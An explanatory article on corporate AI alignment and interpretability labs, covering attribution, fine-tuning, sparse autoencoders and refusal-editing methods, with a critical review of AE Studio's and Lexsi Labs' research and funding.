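# Corporate research labs for AI alignment and interpretability: their aims and their relation to academic and nonprofit research

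## What these labs study and who runs them

A corporate alignment or interpretability lab is a research group inside a company that studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended, or how to find out why they behave as they do. This research is needed because nobody writes an AI model's behaviour by hand. A model is a very large mathematical function, and training repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, on the basis of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers design the training process, but as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they don't need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they don't.

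Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) defines it in terms of only the developer's intentions, and treats it as one part of a larger field that also covers deliberate misuse.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and how that produces its behaviour. Explainability means giving people reasons for a model's individual decisions. Usage varies, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, classifies explainability as part of interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research into why a model made a particular decision from research into how a model solves a whole class of problems. The second is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts and steps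 by which a model computes its output.

### One loan decision, explained twice

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under European data protection law, includes an automated system that scores loan applicants for "good credit". The average score is 0.7, and the system declines a loan to an applicant who scores 0.32. An attribution method then scores each input for its share of the 0.38 difference.

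A common way to divide the difference is the Shapley value, from game theory. The method starts from a reference applicant who scores 0.7, swaps in the refused applicant's details one at a time, and records how far each swap moves the score. The order of the swaps can matter, so the method averages over all orders. In an invented case with two inputs, a short credit history alone lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.50, many recent credit inquiries alone lower it to 0.62, and both together lower it to 0.32. The history lowers the score by 0.20 if it is swapped first and 0.30 if second, an average of 0.25. The inquiries lower it by 0.08 if first and 0.18 if second, an average of 0.13. The two averages sum to 0.38, the full drop from 0.70 to 0.32.

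Lenders can use these scores to choose which reasons to give for refusing credit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) treats the group of inputs with the largest score as the leading candidate for a stated reason. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) works through a declined credit card application in which about 59% of the gap comes from the age of the applicant's credit and about 31% from recent inquiries.

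Scores that add up correctly can still mislead. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) lists a correct sum as a desirable property, but methods that have it can still disagree. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) used real loan records to compare two versions of the Shapley value, which treat correlated inputs differently. Hypothetical applicants who followed one version lowered their predicted default risk much more than those who followed the other.

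A mechanistic account of the same refusal would describe the computation. Suppose researchers open the invented model and find three steps: one subtracts 0.20 for a short history, one subtracts 0.08 for many inquiries, and one subtracts a further 0.10 only when both occur together. The Shapley values split that last 0.10 evenly between the two inputs, so the applicant who reads "history 0.25, inquiries 0.13" cannot tell that the third step exists. Someone who knows about that step can predict what happens to applicants with only one of the two problems, and can remove the step if it is unfair. Shapley values of this kind also depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so two models whose scores match for every applicant will get identical attributions even if their internals are quite different.

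The two fields have recently moved closer together. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes a 2026 revival of explainability through methods that examine a model's internals.

### Changing a model by fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training to change the model's behaviour, and most practical alignment work has relied on it.

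In supervised fine-tuning, people collect example requests with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. The method requires someone who can write the good answers, and it gives the model no direct information about bad ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements instead of written answers. Raters compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more useful, and Delaney and colleagues cite it as an example of safety research that pays for itself. Its known weakness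 is that raters cannot reliably judge work they do not understand.

Preference optimisation uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. This takes less compute than RLHF and is easier to run, but in its basic form the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which doesn't include the answers it gives as training changes it.

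Fine-tuning works well on failures that someone can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods reduced all ten, also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The experiment deliberately excluded problems that have no objective test. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge, which a determined user may still be able to reach. This is one reason to study the model's internals.

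### Activations, features, probes and steering

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a request for something dangerous. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, sets a stricter standard, under which a feature is interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Individual neurons, the single numbers in the list, rarely meet this standard because most respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns, as long as only a few features are active at once.

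A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. They gather activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then fit a weight to each activation value so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Probes take little compute to run, but they need labelled examples and find only correlations. A probe can detect a property in the activations even if that property plays no part in what the model does next.

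In steering, researchers change a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a chosen pattern, to test directly how the activations affect the output. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports experiments that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, using only the first few words of random text. Adding the difference back into the model made it write text resembling the fine-tuning material.

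### The sparse autoencoder

Probes find only what researchers already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns its own dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. It takes an activation $x$, converts it into a list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from those strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

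ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, the pattern that belongs to one feature. Training looks for the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ that make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths times a constant λ that the researchers choose. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this objective to the activations of small language models.

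In this example, the activation is $x = (3,\ 0.1,\ 4)$, λ is 0.2, and the dictionary has four features. Features one to three each reproduce a single number, and the fourth has the pattern (0.6, 0, 0.8). The fourth feature's encoder weights are those same numbers and its offset is zero, so its strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The other features have offsets of −5, which keep them at zero. The decoder has no offset, so it returns 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 0, 4), which misses only the 0.1 in the middle. The table compares this result with two alternatives.

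| Active features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three, at 3, 0.1 and 4 | (3, 0.1, 4) | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Fourth only, at 5 | (3, 0, 4) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Fourth only, at 4.9 | (2.94, 0, 3.92) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The objective favours one feature with a small error over three features with none, as intended. But the last row shows that slightly understating the feature's strength, at 4.9, gives a lower total than the more accurate 5. A newer variant penalises the number of active features and ignores their strength. With the same λ, the totals become 0.21 at strength 5 and 0.22 at 4.9, so the more accurate value now has the lower total. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this variant at the Chinese company Alibaba to build dictionaries for three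 of its Qwen3 models.

He and colleagues also used features from these dictionaries to steer the models towards refusing requests. Their test counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the model then helped.

It is harder to say how much of a model these dictionaries capture. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in which replacing the real activations with ones rebuilt by an autoencoder cut performance by 10% when the autoencoder had trained on data for the specific task, and by 40% when it had trained on general text. The computing required is also a concern, because every layer needs its own autoencoder, typically with more parameters than the layer itself. A dictionary also lists what the activations contain without showing how the model computes with them. Researchers study that computation by looking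 for circuits, small sets of connected parts that carry out a particular behaviour.

### Four kinds of corporate lab

The best-known labs are teams inside the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The parent company funds the work from its revenue and its investors' money. The stated aim is to make the company's own future systems safe, and OpenAI calls this research critical to its mission. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development from the three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 31 on improving human feedback, 19 on mechanistic interpretability and none on the risks of many AI systems interacting. The pattern fits the incentives they describe, which are reputation, regulation and more useful products, though the count excludes any research the companies did not publish.

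Start-ups such as Goodfire and Guide Labs sell interpretability as their product. Their money comes from investors at first and is expected to come from customers later, so their methods have to be worth buying. Lexsi Labs, by contrast, is the research arm of an enterprise software company, whose business pays for research into models that customers can explain and control. Regulation helps to create a market for such models, because many governments have considered rules that would require explainable decisions in important settings such as lending.

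The fourth kind is a consultancy that pays for alignment research from its ordinary revenue, and AE Studio is the main example. The company started in 2016 as a software consultancy under Judd Rosenblatt. It originally planned to put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, hoping they would make people capable enough to solve problems like alignment. When language models improved quickly in 2022, the company decided that the interfaces would arrive too late and began working on alignment directly.

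AE Studio had about 150 staff when it set out its first alignment agenda. The agenda listed ten "neglected approaches", which ranged from copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy to lobbying governments for research money. The company argued that nobody knows which idea will work and most researchers concentrate on a few programmes, so many small attempts at unpopular ideas should explore more of the possibilities. This is reasonable, but it gives no way to tell a neglected idea from one that others dropped for good reason, and the company conceded that many of its guesses might be ill-conceived. It also planned to lend its engineers to alignment researchers who had more ideas than time.

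AE Studio's account of who pays for its alignment research has changed. In *AE and AI Alignment*, the company presents its consulting profits as a guarantee of independence, because they free it from any financial incentive to hurry towards human-level AI. In 2025 it called its research "self-funded and independent", but by November 2026 it was describing its team as "Independent and grant-funded". 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, still wrote in August 2026 that commercial development work funds the alignment work, and both descriptions may well be true. The AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit that AE Studio founded, names the UK government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic among its funders. Goodfire has been a client of AE Studio, which also markets its research to US defence and intelligence agencies. Having several sources of income makes the firm less dependent on any one of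 them, but a group that takes money from a frontier developer is less detached from the race to human-level AI than the original claim implied.

Its best-documented result came out of that connection. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that confines dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a model. The researchers add a small block of neurons to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for instance, the virology block learns from every example while the general weights learn from only some of them. Deleting the block removes most of the knowledge. In tests on an 800-million-parameter model with four sensitive subjects, one training run came close to matching five separate models, each trained without some of the sensitive material. The removal also withstood attempts to train the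 knowledge back in, whereas a standard "unlearning" method failed that test almost completely.

LoRA, an older technique that adds small removable adapters to a finished model, did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison. GRAM did better when several blocks were active together and when half the training data had no labels. The largest model had 5 billion parameters. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Eight of the eleven authors work at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, which also supported the computing.

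### Universities, nonprofits and government institutes

Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders need activations, and a company that keeps its weights private normally gives outsiders only the model's output. A team inside a frontier developer can therefore study the newest models, and it can use the company's computing power. It has less control over its time and what it publishes, since the company can move it to work on the next release or withhold its results. Delaney and colleagues say a company might withhold safety results because they could help competitors or matter for national security, or because nobody wants to spend weeks writing the paper. The other three kinds of corporate lab usually lack frontier weights too, and work on their own models or on open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download.

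University groups depend on open-weight models too. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. That is close enough for much interpretability research. Delaney and colleagues think the subject suits universities because it does not need the largest models and produces publishable papers. Academics can stay with a question for years and publish what they find. They are most often short of computing power. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, announced up to £5 million in cloud credits for alignment projects and said the credits would allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

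Nonprofits choose their own subjects and can hire full-time researchers without teaching duties, as long as donors fund them. Budgets vary widely. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had secured more than $30 million from several funders, and it aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, spread a little over $10 million across 27 projects, an average of roughly $370,000 each. A nonprofit needs the company's permission to examine a closed model from the inside, and the company can attach conditions to what the nonprofit publishes.

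Government institutes have public money, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also has its own research teams. It has given outside researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million through a fund that can also provide computing power. The fund has private backers too, which UK AISI says include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. UK AISI has no frontier model of its own, so it depends on developers' cooperation for access to closed models.

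## Lexsi Labs: the research arm of an enterprise software company

Lexsi Labs is the research group of Arya.ai, a Mumbai company that sells AI software to banks and insurers. Vinay Kumar Sankarapu and Deekshith Marla founded Arya.ai in 2013. In April 2024 Aurionpro Solutions, a listed Indian company that supplies software to banks, payment firms and governments, announced that it was buying 67% of Arya.ai. Aurionpro (2024) put its total investment at about $16.5 million, which covered existing shares and new capital. At the time, Arya.ai had more than 100 clients, mostly in India and South-East Asia.

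Those clients largely explain why the lab exists. When Aurionpro announced the deal, Sankarapu said that deploying a new model is fairly easy, but a bank or insurer also needs it to be explainable, auditable and safe to use. Arya.ai already offered a fine-tuning service and was about to launch AryaXAI, a tool for monitoring and governing models in use. Explanation and fine-tuning later became the lab's main research subjects.

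Business Standard's *Aurionpro Solutions Limited* (2025) reports that Aurionpro notified the stock exchange on 24 April 2025 that its subsidiary was opening the AryaXAI AI Alignment Lab in Paris and Mumbai. According to the launch statement in IT Voice's *Aurionpro's subsidiary AryaXAI Launches AryaXAI AI Alignment Labs in Paris and Mumbai*, the lab would produce "scalable frameworks for explainability, alignment, and risk management" and new methods for training and aligning models, make open-source releases, and work with universities. Sankarapu gave the academic institutions around Paris as a reason for choosing the city. In DQ Channels' *Aurionpro Company AryaXAI Sets up AI Alignment Labs in Paris and Mumbai*, he listed practical benefits: managing risk, faster fine-tuning, and pruning, which means removing parts that a model can do without.

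By November 2025 the lab had become Lexsi Labs and added an office in London. It now describes its goal as safe superintelligence. It also wants its research to feed directly into its commercial platform, which offers customers audit logs, testing tools and rules that constrain a model while it runs.

### Following a decision back through the network

The lab's main work on transparency dates from just before the official launch. *DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution method for neural networks that process tables, images or text. DLBacktrace records every intermediate value as the network computes its output. It then gives the output a relevance score, normally 1, and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs until the scores reach the original data, such as an applicant's income or credit history.

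A unit $j$ multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $W_{ij}$ and adds the results to a constant, the bias $b_j$. An activation function then converts this total into the unit's output. DLBacktrace's default mode adds up the positive contributions, $X_{pj}$, and the negative ones, $X_{nj}$, separately, so that the total is

$$T_j = X_{pj} + X_{nj} + b_j$$

The unit's relevance $r_j$ splits into three parts in proportion to these sums:

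$$R_{pj} = \frac{X_{pj}}{T_j}\,r_j, \qquad R_{nj} = \frac{X_{nj}}{T_j}\,r_j, \qquad R_{bj} = \frac{b_j}{T_j}\,r_j$$

Each input then receives a share of the positive or the negative part:

$$r_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{W_{ij}x_i}{X_{pj}}\,R_{pj} & \text{if } W_{ij}x_i > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{-W_{ij}x_i}{X_{nj}}\,R_{nj} & \text{if } W_{ij}x_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from each. The rule is different for saturated units, whose activation function has flattened out so that a change in their total input barely affects their output. If the function is flat at its low end, positive contributions get no relevance, and if it is flat at its high end, negative ones get none.

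Take an unsaturated unit with relevance 1, contributions of +3, +1 and −1, and a bias of +1. The positive sum is 4, the negative sum is −1 and the total is 4. The three parts are therefore 1, −0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1. The first two inputs receive 0.75 and 0.25. The third receives

$$\frac{-(-1)}{-1} \times (-0.25) = 0.25$$

The inputs now receive a total of 1.25, or 1.5 with the bias, although the unit had only 1 to distribute, so the printed formula does not conserve relevance. If the formula had no minus sign, the third input would receive −0.25 and the total, including the bias, would be 1. The excess is much larger when big contributions cancel. For example, with contributions of +10 and −9 and no bias, the inputs receive 10 and 9, which is 19 times the unit's relevance.

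The minus sign also hides whether an input raised or lowered the unit's output. Suppose the unit measures the risk that a borrower will default. The +1 input raised the risk and the −1 input lowered it, yet both score 0.25. In a network with ReLU units and a positive output total, no input can receive a negative score under this rule. Sankarapu and colleagues describe each input as receiving "a fraction of the overall weightage", but the scores can add up to more than the whole. Their software may handle the sign differently from the printed formula. They also offer a contrastive mode, which scores support and opposition separately and would be better for a lender that has to tell an applicant what counted against them.

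### The older method behind it

DLBacktrace closely resembles layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and other institutions introduced in 2015. LRP also starts at the output and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Its basic rule is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}x_i}{T_j}\,r_j$$

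DLBacktrace's formula for positive contributions simplifies to exactly this, and its formula for negative contributions differs only in the minus sign. In the example above, LRP assigns relevance of 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25 to the inputs and 0.25 to the bias, so relevance is conserved. Another version of LRP treats positive and negative contributions separately, as DLBacktrace does.

Sankarapu and colleagues call their method novel and do not cite the 2015 paper. They do cite AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of LRP to language models by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, but only as the source of the metrics for their text experiment. They do not compare DLBacktrace with any version of LRP, so their benchmarks cannot show whether it improves on the existing method most similar to it.

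Sankarapu and colleagues also do not examine a known weakness of such methods. Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that many methods of this kind, including LRP, produce explanations that hardly depend on the network's later layers. This is partly because repeated multiplication by non-negative numbers gradually removes the information about which output the relevance came from. DLBacktrace's default rule also produces non-negative scores in ordinary ReLU networks. Sankarapu and colleagues cite the paper only for the general point that explanation methods can conflict.

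### Results on loans, images and text

The loan experiment is the closest to Arya.ai's own market. It used 1,024 cases from the US lender Lending Club and a small network that classified 89% of loans correctly. The experiment compared DLBacktrace with LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On a measure called MPRT, where lower is better, DLBacktrace scored 0.562, SHAP 0.684 and LIME 0.933. On complexity, where a lower score means a simpler explanation, SHAP scored 1.234, DLBacktrace 2.201 and LIME 2.57.

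The MPRT result is hard to interpret. Sankarapu and colleagues spell out the abbreviation as "Maximal Perturbation Robustness Test" and describe a test that changes the input. In Quantus, an evaluation toolkit they cite, MPRT is a test that scrambles the model's weights layer by layer and checks whether the explanation changes. The paper's table has a separate score for each layer, which fits the Quantus version better. If they ran that version, the result is some reassurance about the later-layer problem, at least in a four-layer network.

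The image test used 500 pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. DLBacktrace's relevance scores had a correlation of 0.199 with the effect of changing the corresponding pixels, while four gradient-based methods scored between 0.009 and 0.018. DLBacktrace also did best when the researchers removed the most relevant pixels first, scoring 0.199 against 0.249 to 0.253 (lower is better). Its explanations were far less sensitive to small changes in the image, at 0.617 against 154 or more, although the other methods' averages exclude some infinite values. These leads are large, but the other methods did very poorly, and a correlation of 0.2 is itself low. The classifier was also right only 75.85% of the time, while networks of its type usually exceed 90% on this collection. The researchers themselves observe that poor models tend to give unstable explanations.

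The text experiment went less well. A version of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers replaced words with a blank marker and tracked the model's confidence, starting first with the words each method had rated most relevant and then with the least relevant. With a good method, confidence falls sharply in the first case and stays high in the second. Delta AUC measures the gap between the two, so higher is better.

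| Method | Most relevant words first (lower is better) | Least relevant words first (higher is better) | Delta AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −6.7 | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.6 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| Attention rollout | 16.1 | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| DLBacktrace | 15.4 | 30.7 | 15.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 20.0 | 21.7 | 1.8 |
| Random scores | 25.1 | 25.7 | 0.6 |
| Input gradient | 27.8 | 19.3 | −8.4 |

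Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank text to the real one, beat DLBacktrace by a factor of 3.5. Sankarapu and colleagues acknowledge this but still conclude that DLBacktrace performs better "across various model types". The results support this conclusion only for one small loan network and one mediocre image classifier.

DLBacktrace does have an advantage that these scores don't measure, which it shares with LRP. It produces the same result every time and needs no reference case, whereas Integrated Gradients needs a blank input and Shapley values need something like the average loan applicant. A bank defending an explanation to an auditor would therefore not have to justify its choice of reference case.

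The five people who wrote the DLBacktrace paper also built xai_evals, a library for scoring and comparing explanation methods. Lexsi Labs presents it as a way for companies to pick a method that will satisfy regulators, auditors and customers. The lab therefore supplies both an explanation method and a tool for judging such methods. This is less worrying because the code is public, so anyone can run the library on DLBacktrace's competitors.

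### Teaching a model to refuse by editing a circuit

The lab's most substantial result on fine-tuning is a method for making a language model refuse one kind of request while still answering harmless ones. Steering can also do this, but it adds a step to every answer the model gives. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead edit the weights once, so a company can run the edited model like any other.

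The researchers first look for the circuit behind refusal. They run the model twice on a harmful prompt, followed once by the opening words of a refusal and once by the opening words of a compliant answer. They collected more than 100 openings of each kind. A technique called EAP-IG then moves from one run to the other in small steps and adds up how strongly each channel affects the model's prediction of the next word. A channel is one column of weights in a layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each word position separately. The researchers average the size of the scores over all prompts and select the top 15% or 20% of channels as the mask, which contains less than 5% of the model's weights.

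Next, they make two copies of the original model and train both on the same harmful prompts. One copy learns to begin with a refusal and the other learns to begin by complying. In both copies only the weights inside the mask can change. The researchers subtract the second copy from the first and add the difference to the original weights:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

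$\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta^{+}$ for the refusing copy and $\theta^{-}$ for the complying one. The subtraction cancels whatever both copies learned, such as the general style of the prompts, and leaves the difference between refusing and complying. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For each model and category, the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 3. They kept the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while refusals of harmless prompts stayed below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal prompts.

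They tested six open-weight models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families on five categories of harm. Across the 30 combinations, the edited models refused 14.2% to 92.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 1.0% to 64.6% for the original models. The researchers reported that the edited models also refused 0.6% to 12.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for the originals. Ordinary steering was much less selective. On crime prompts, it made the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model refuse 90.2% of harmful requests and 68.0% of harmless ones, while with C-Δθ the figures were 90.8% and 2.8%.

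A harder comparison is with the same weight edit made without the mask, so that it can change any channel in the same parts of the model. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of prompts refused, first for harmful prompts and then for harmless ones.

| Model and category | Original model | Edit without the mask | C-Δθ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
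| Llama 3.1 8B, hate | 61.8 / 1.4 | 79.6 / 0.8 | 83.6 / 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 4.4 / 1.2 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 90.8 / 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, hate | 64.6 / 0.4 | 85.0 / 1.0 | 91.0 / 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, health | 4.6 / 0.4 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 |
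| Gemma 3 4B, legal | 1.0 / 0.4 | 34.0 / 6.4 | 36.8 / 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 74.2 / 3.2 |

Kasliwal and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the mask cuts refusals of harmless prompts from 15.4% to 2.6% with very little loss on the other measure. No other row shows an effect that large. C-Δθ beats the unmasked edit on both measures in only two of the ten rows, Llama on health and Gemma on crime. In most of the others, it gains a little on one measure and loses a little on the other. On sexual content, the Llama model refused almost twice as many harmless prompts with the mask as without it. The mask seems to help on balance, but these results don't support the claim that C-Δθ dominates the unmasked edit.

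C-Δθ did worst on legal and health prompts, refusing on average about 39% of harmful legal prompts and 41% of harmful health prompts across the six models. Its best health result was 66.4%, on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which still answered about a third of the harmful prompts. Refusals of harmless health questions reached 10.8% on one of the Llama models. The researchers suggest that the original models do not separate harmful from harmless questions clearly enough in health and law, and that larger models do better there. But the largest model they tested, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, had the lowest score of all, 14.2% on health. These results are awkward for a lab whose parent sells to insurers and which markets itself partly to healthcare, since those customers are the most likely to want a model that declines to give medical advice but still answers routine questions.

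To check that they had found the right circuit, the researchers repeated the edit on the channels with the lowest scores. On average, the Llama model then refused 20 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than after the original edit, which supports their choice of channels. For the Gemma model, the average gap was under 4 points. On health prompts, editing the lowest-scoring channels led Gemma to refuse more harmful prompts than the original edit did (62.6% against 52.2%), though it also refused 26.4% of harmless ones. In Gemma, then, training almost any set of channels on refusals produces much of the increase in refusals.

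The five masks were also similar. On the Llama model, any two shared on average 57% of the channels that appeared in either, compared with about 11% for two random selections of the same size. Consistent with this overlap, the Llama model that had learned to refuse crime prompts also refused 90% of the health prompts in a separate test, up from 50%. Kasliwal and colleagues consider this a welcome transfer of safety, but it would be a drawback for a customer who wants to block only one category.

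The edits did little damage to general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed within 1.5 points of the original, though scores for following detailed instructions fell by as much as 8.5 points on the Llama model. The edited models were much harder to trick into harmful answers, even with unfamiliar attacks. These figures come from one training run per setting, and other AI models judged what counted as a refusal, with little checking against human judgement.

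Most of the components came from outside the lab. Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov developed EAP-IG at the University of Amsterdam and the Technion in Israel. The paired harmful and harmless prompts come from Bruce Lee and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger had already shown how to edit a model using the difference between two opposite fine-tunes. The idea that refusal depends on a compact structure inside the model owes much to a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi, then an independent researcher, with co-authors at ETH Zurich and elsewhere. Kasliwal and colleagues credit this earlier work, unlike the DLBacktrace paper, which does not credit LRP. Their own contribution was to use the circuit to select which weights the edit may change.

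The lab has since used the same approach for unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) addresses the problem that knowledge that seems to be gone can return when a company compresses the model's weights to save memory. The experiments measure forgetting before and after compression. The researchers used a single high-end graphics processor because the software for finding circuits set its scores to zero, without warning, when they spread a model over several.

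### Open tools, and who uses them

AlignTune is more of an engineering contribution. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built it as a single interface to two popular software packages for fine-tuning language models, and they state that it contains no new training algorithms. It keeps the packages apart because one of them, Unsloth, alters a shared software library as soon as it loads. Without that separation, two experiments with identical settings could give different results depending on which package loaded first.

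It also comes with 43 ready-made reward functions, including some for medical accuracy, legal compliance and financial accuracy. Users can combine several into one score and train a reward model on the result. This is cheaper than collecting the human comparisons used in RLHF, but the reward model then learns to reproduce the scoring rules' results. A bank would still have to check how well the "legal compliance" score reflects what the law requires.

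The lab has largely kept its promise of open release. DLBacktrace, xai_evals, AlignTune and the lab's models for tabular data are all public. It is harder to establish how much people outside the lab use them. Lexsi Labs lists 301 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Of the ten at the top of the list, nine showed 11 downloads or fewer and one showed 195. Many of these models are by-products of experiments that nobody would expect to become popular, so the low counts are weak evidence of how widely the main tools are used.

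The lab's publications show little of the promised work with universities. DLBacktrace has five authors and C-Δθ has three, all of whom list the company as their affiliation. AlignTune has eight authors, one of whom, Chirag Chawla, was an intern from the chemistry department of the Indian Institute of Technology in Varanasi. Pratinav Seth, who leads a team of more than six researchers at the lab, wrote his papers for the lab with colleagues and interns. He also lists co-authors from McGill University, the Indian Institute of Science and several other universities, but those papers are about subjects such as abandoned oil wells and eye disease, and some came out of positions he held before he joined the lab.

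The lab's relationship with academia consists mostly of recruiting interns and building on university methods, as it did in C-Δθ. Seth counts more than ten interns across India and Paris. The International Joint Conference on Neural Networks accepted the lab's DLBacktrace paper in 2025, and several other papers went to workshops. None of this amounts to joint research of the kind the launch statement suggested, but the lab is less than two years old and may have collaborations that have not yet produced papers.

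### From explaining models to building them for tables

Aurionpro's *Lexsi Labs unveils Orion-MSP, a new state-of-the-art Tabular Foundation Model* (2025) announced the lab's November 2025 release of a model that makes predictions from tables, such as a bank's customer records or an insurer's claims. Orion-MSP takes in a table of past cases with known outcomes along with the new cases, and predicts the missing outcomes without further training, whereas companies normally train a separate model for each such task. The lab released TabTune at the same time, which lets users run and fine-tune this model and its competitors, and check them for fairness and for whether their confidence scores match their accuracy. The lab describes a sister model, Orion-BiX, as a modified version of TabICL, which came from the French public research institute Inria.

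Aurionpro presented the release as a step towards "Safe SuperIntelligence", but the connection is thin. A model that predicts insurance claims more accurately is useful to insurers, but greater accuracy does not make it aligned. Such a model may even make the lab's original problem harder. Many lenders still use simple statistical models whose reasoning a person can read, which they would lose by switching to a large neural network. The announcement mentions fairness and confidence checks but no way to explain an individual prediction, which was the purpose of DLBacktrace.

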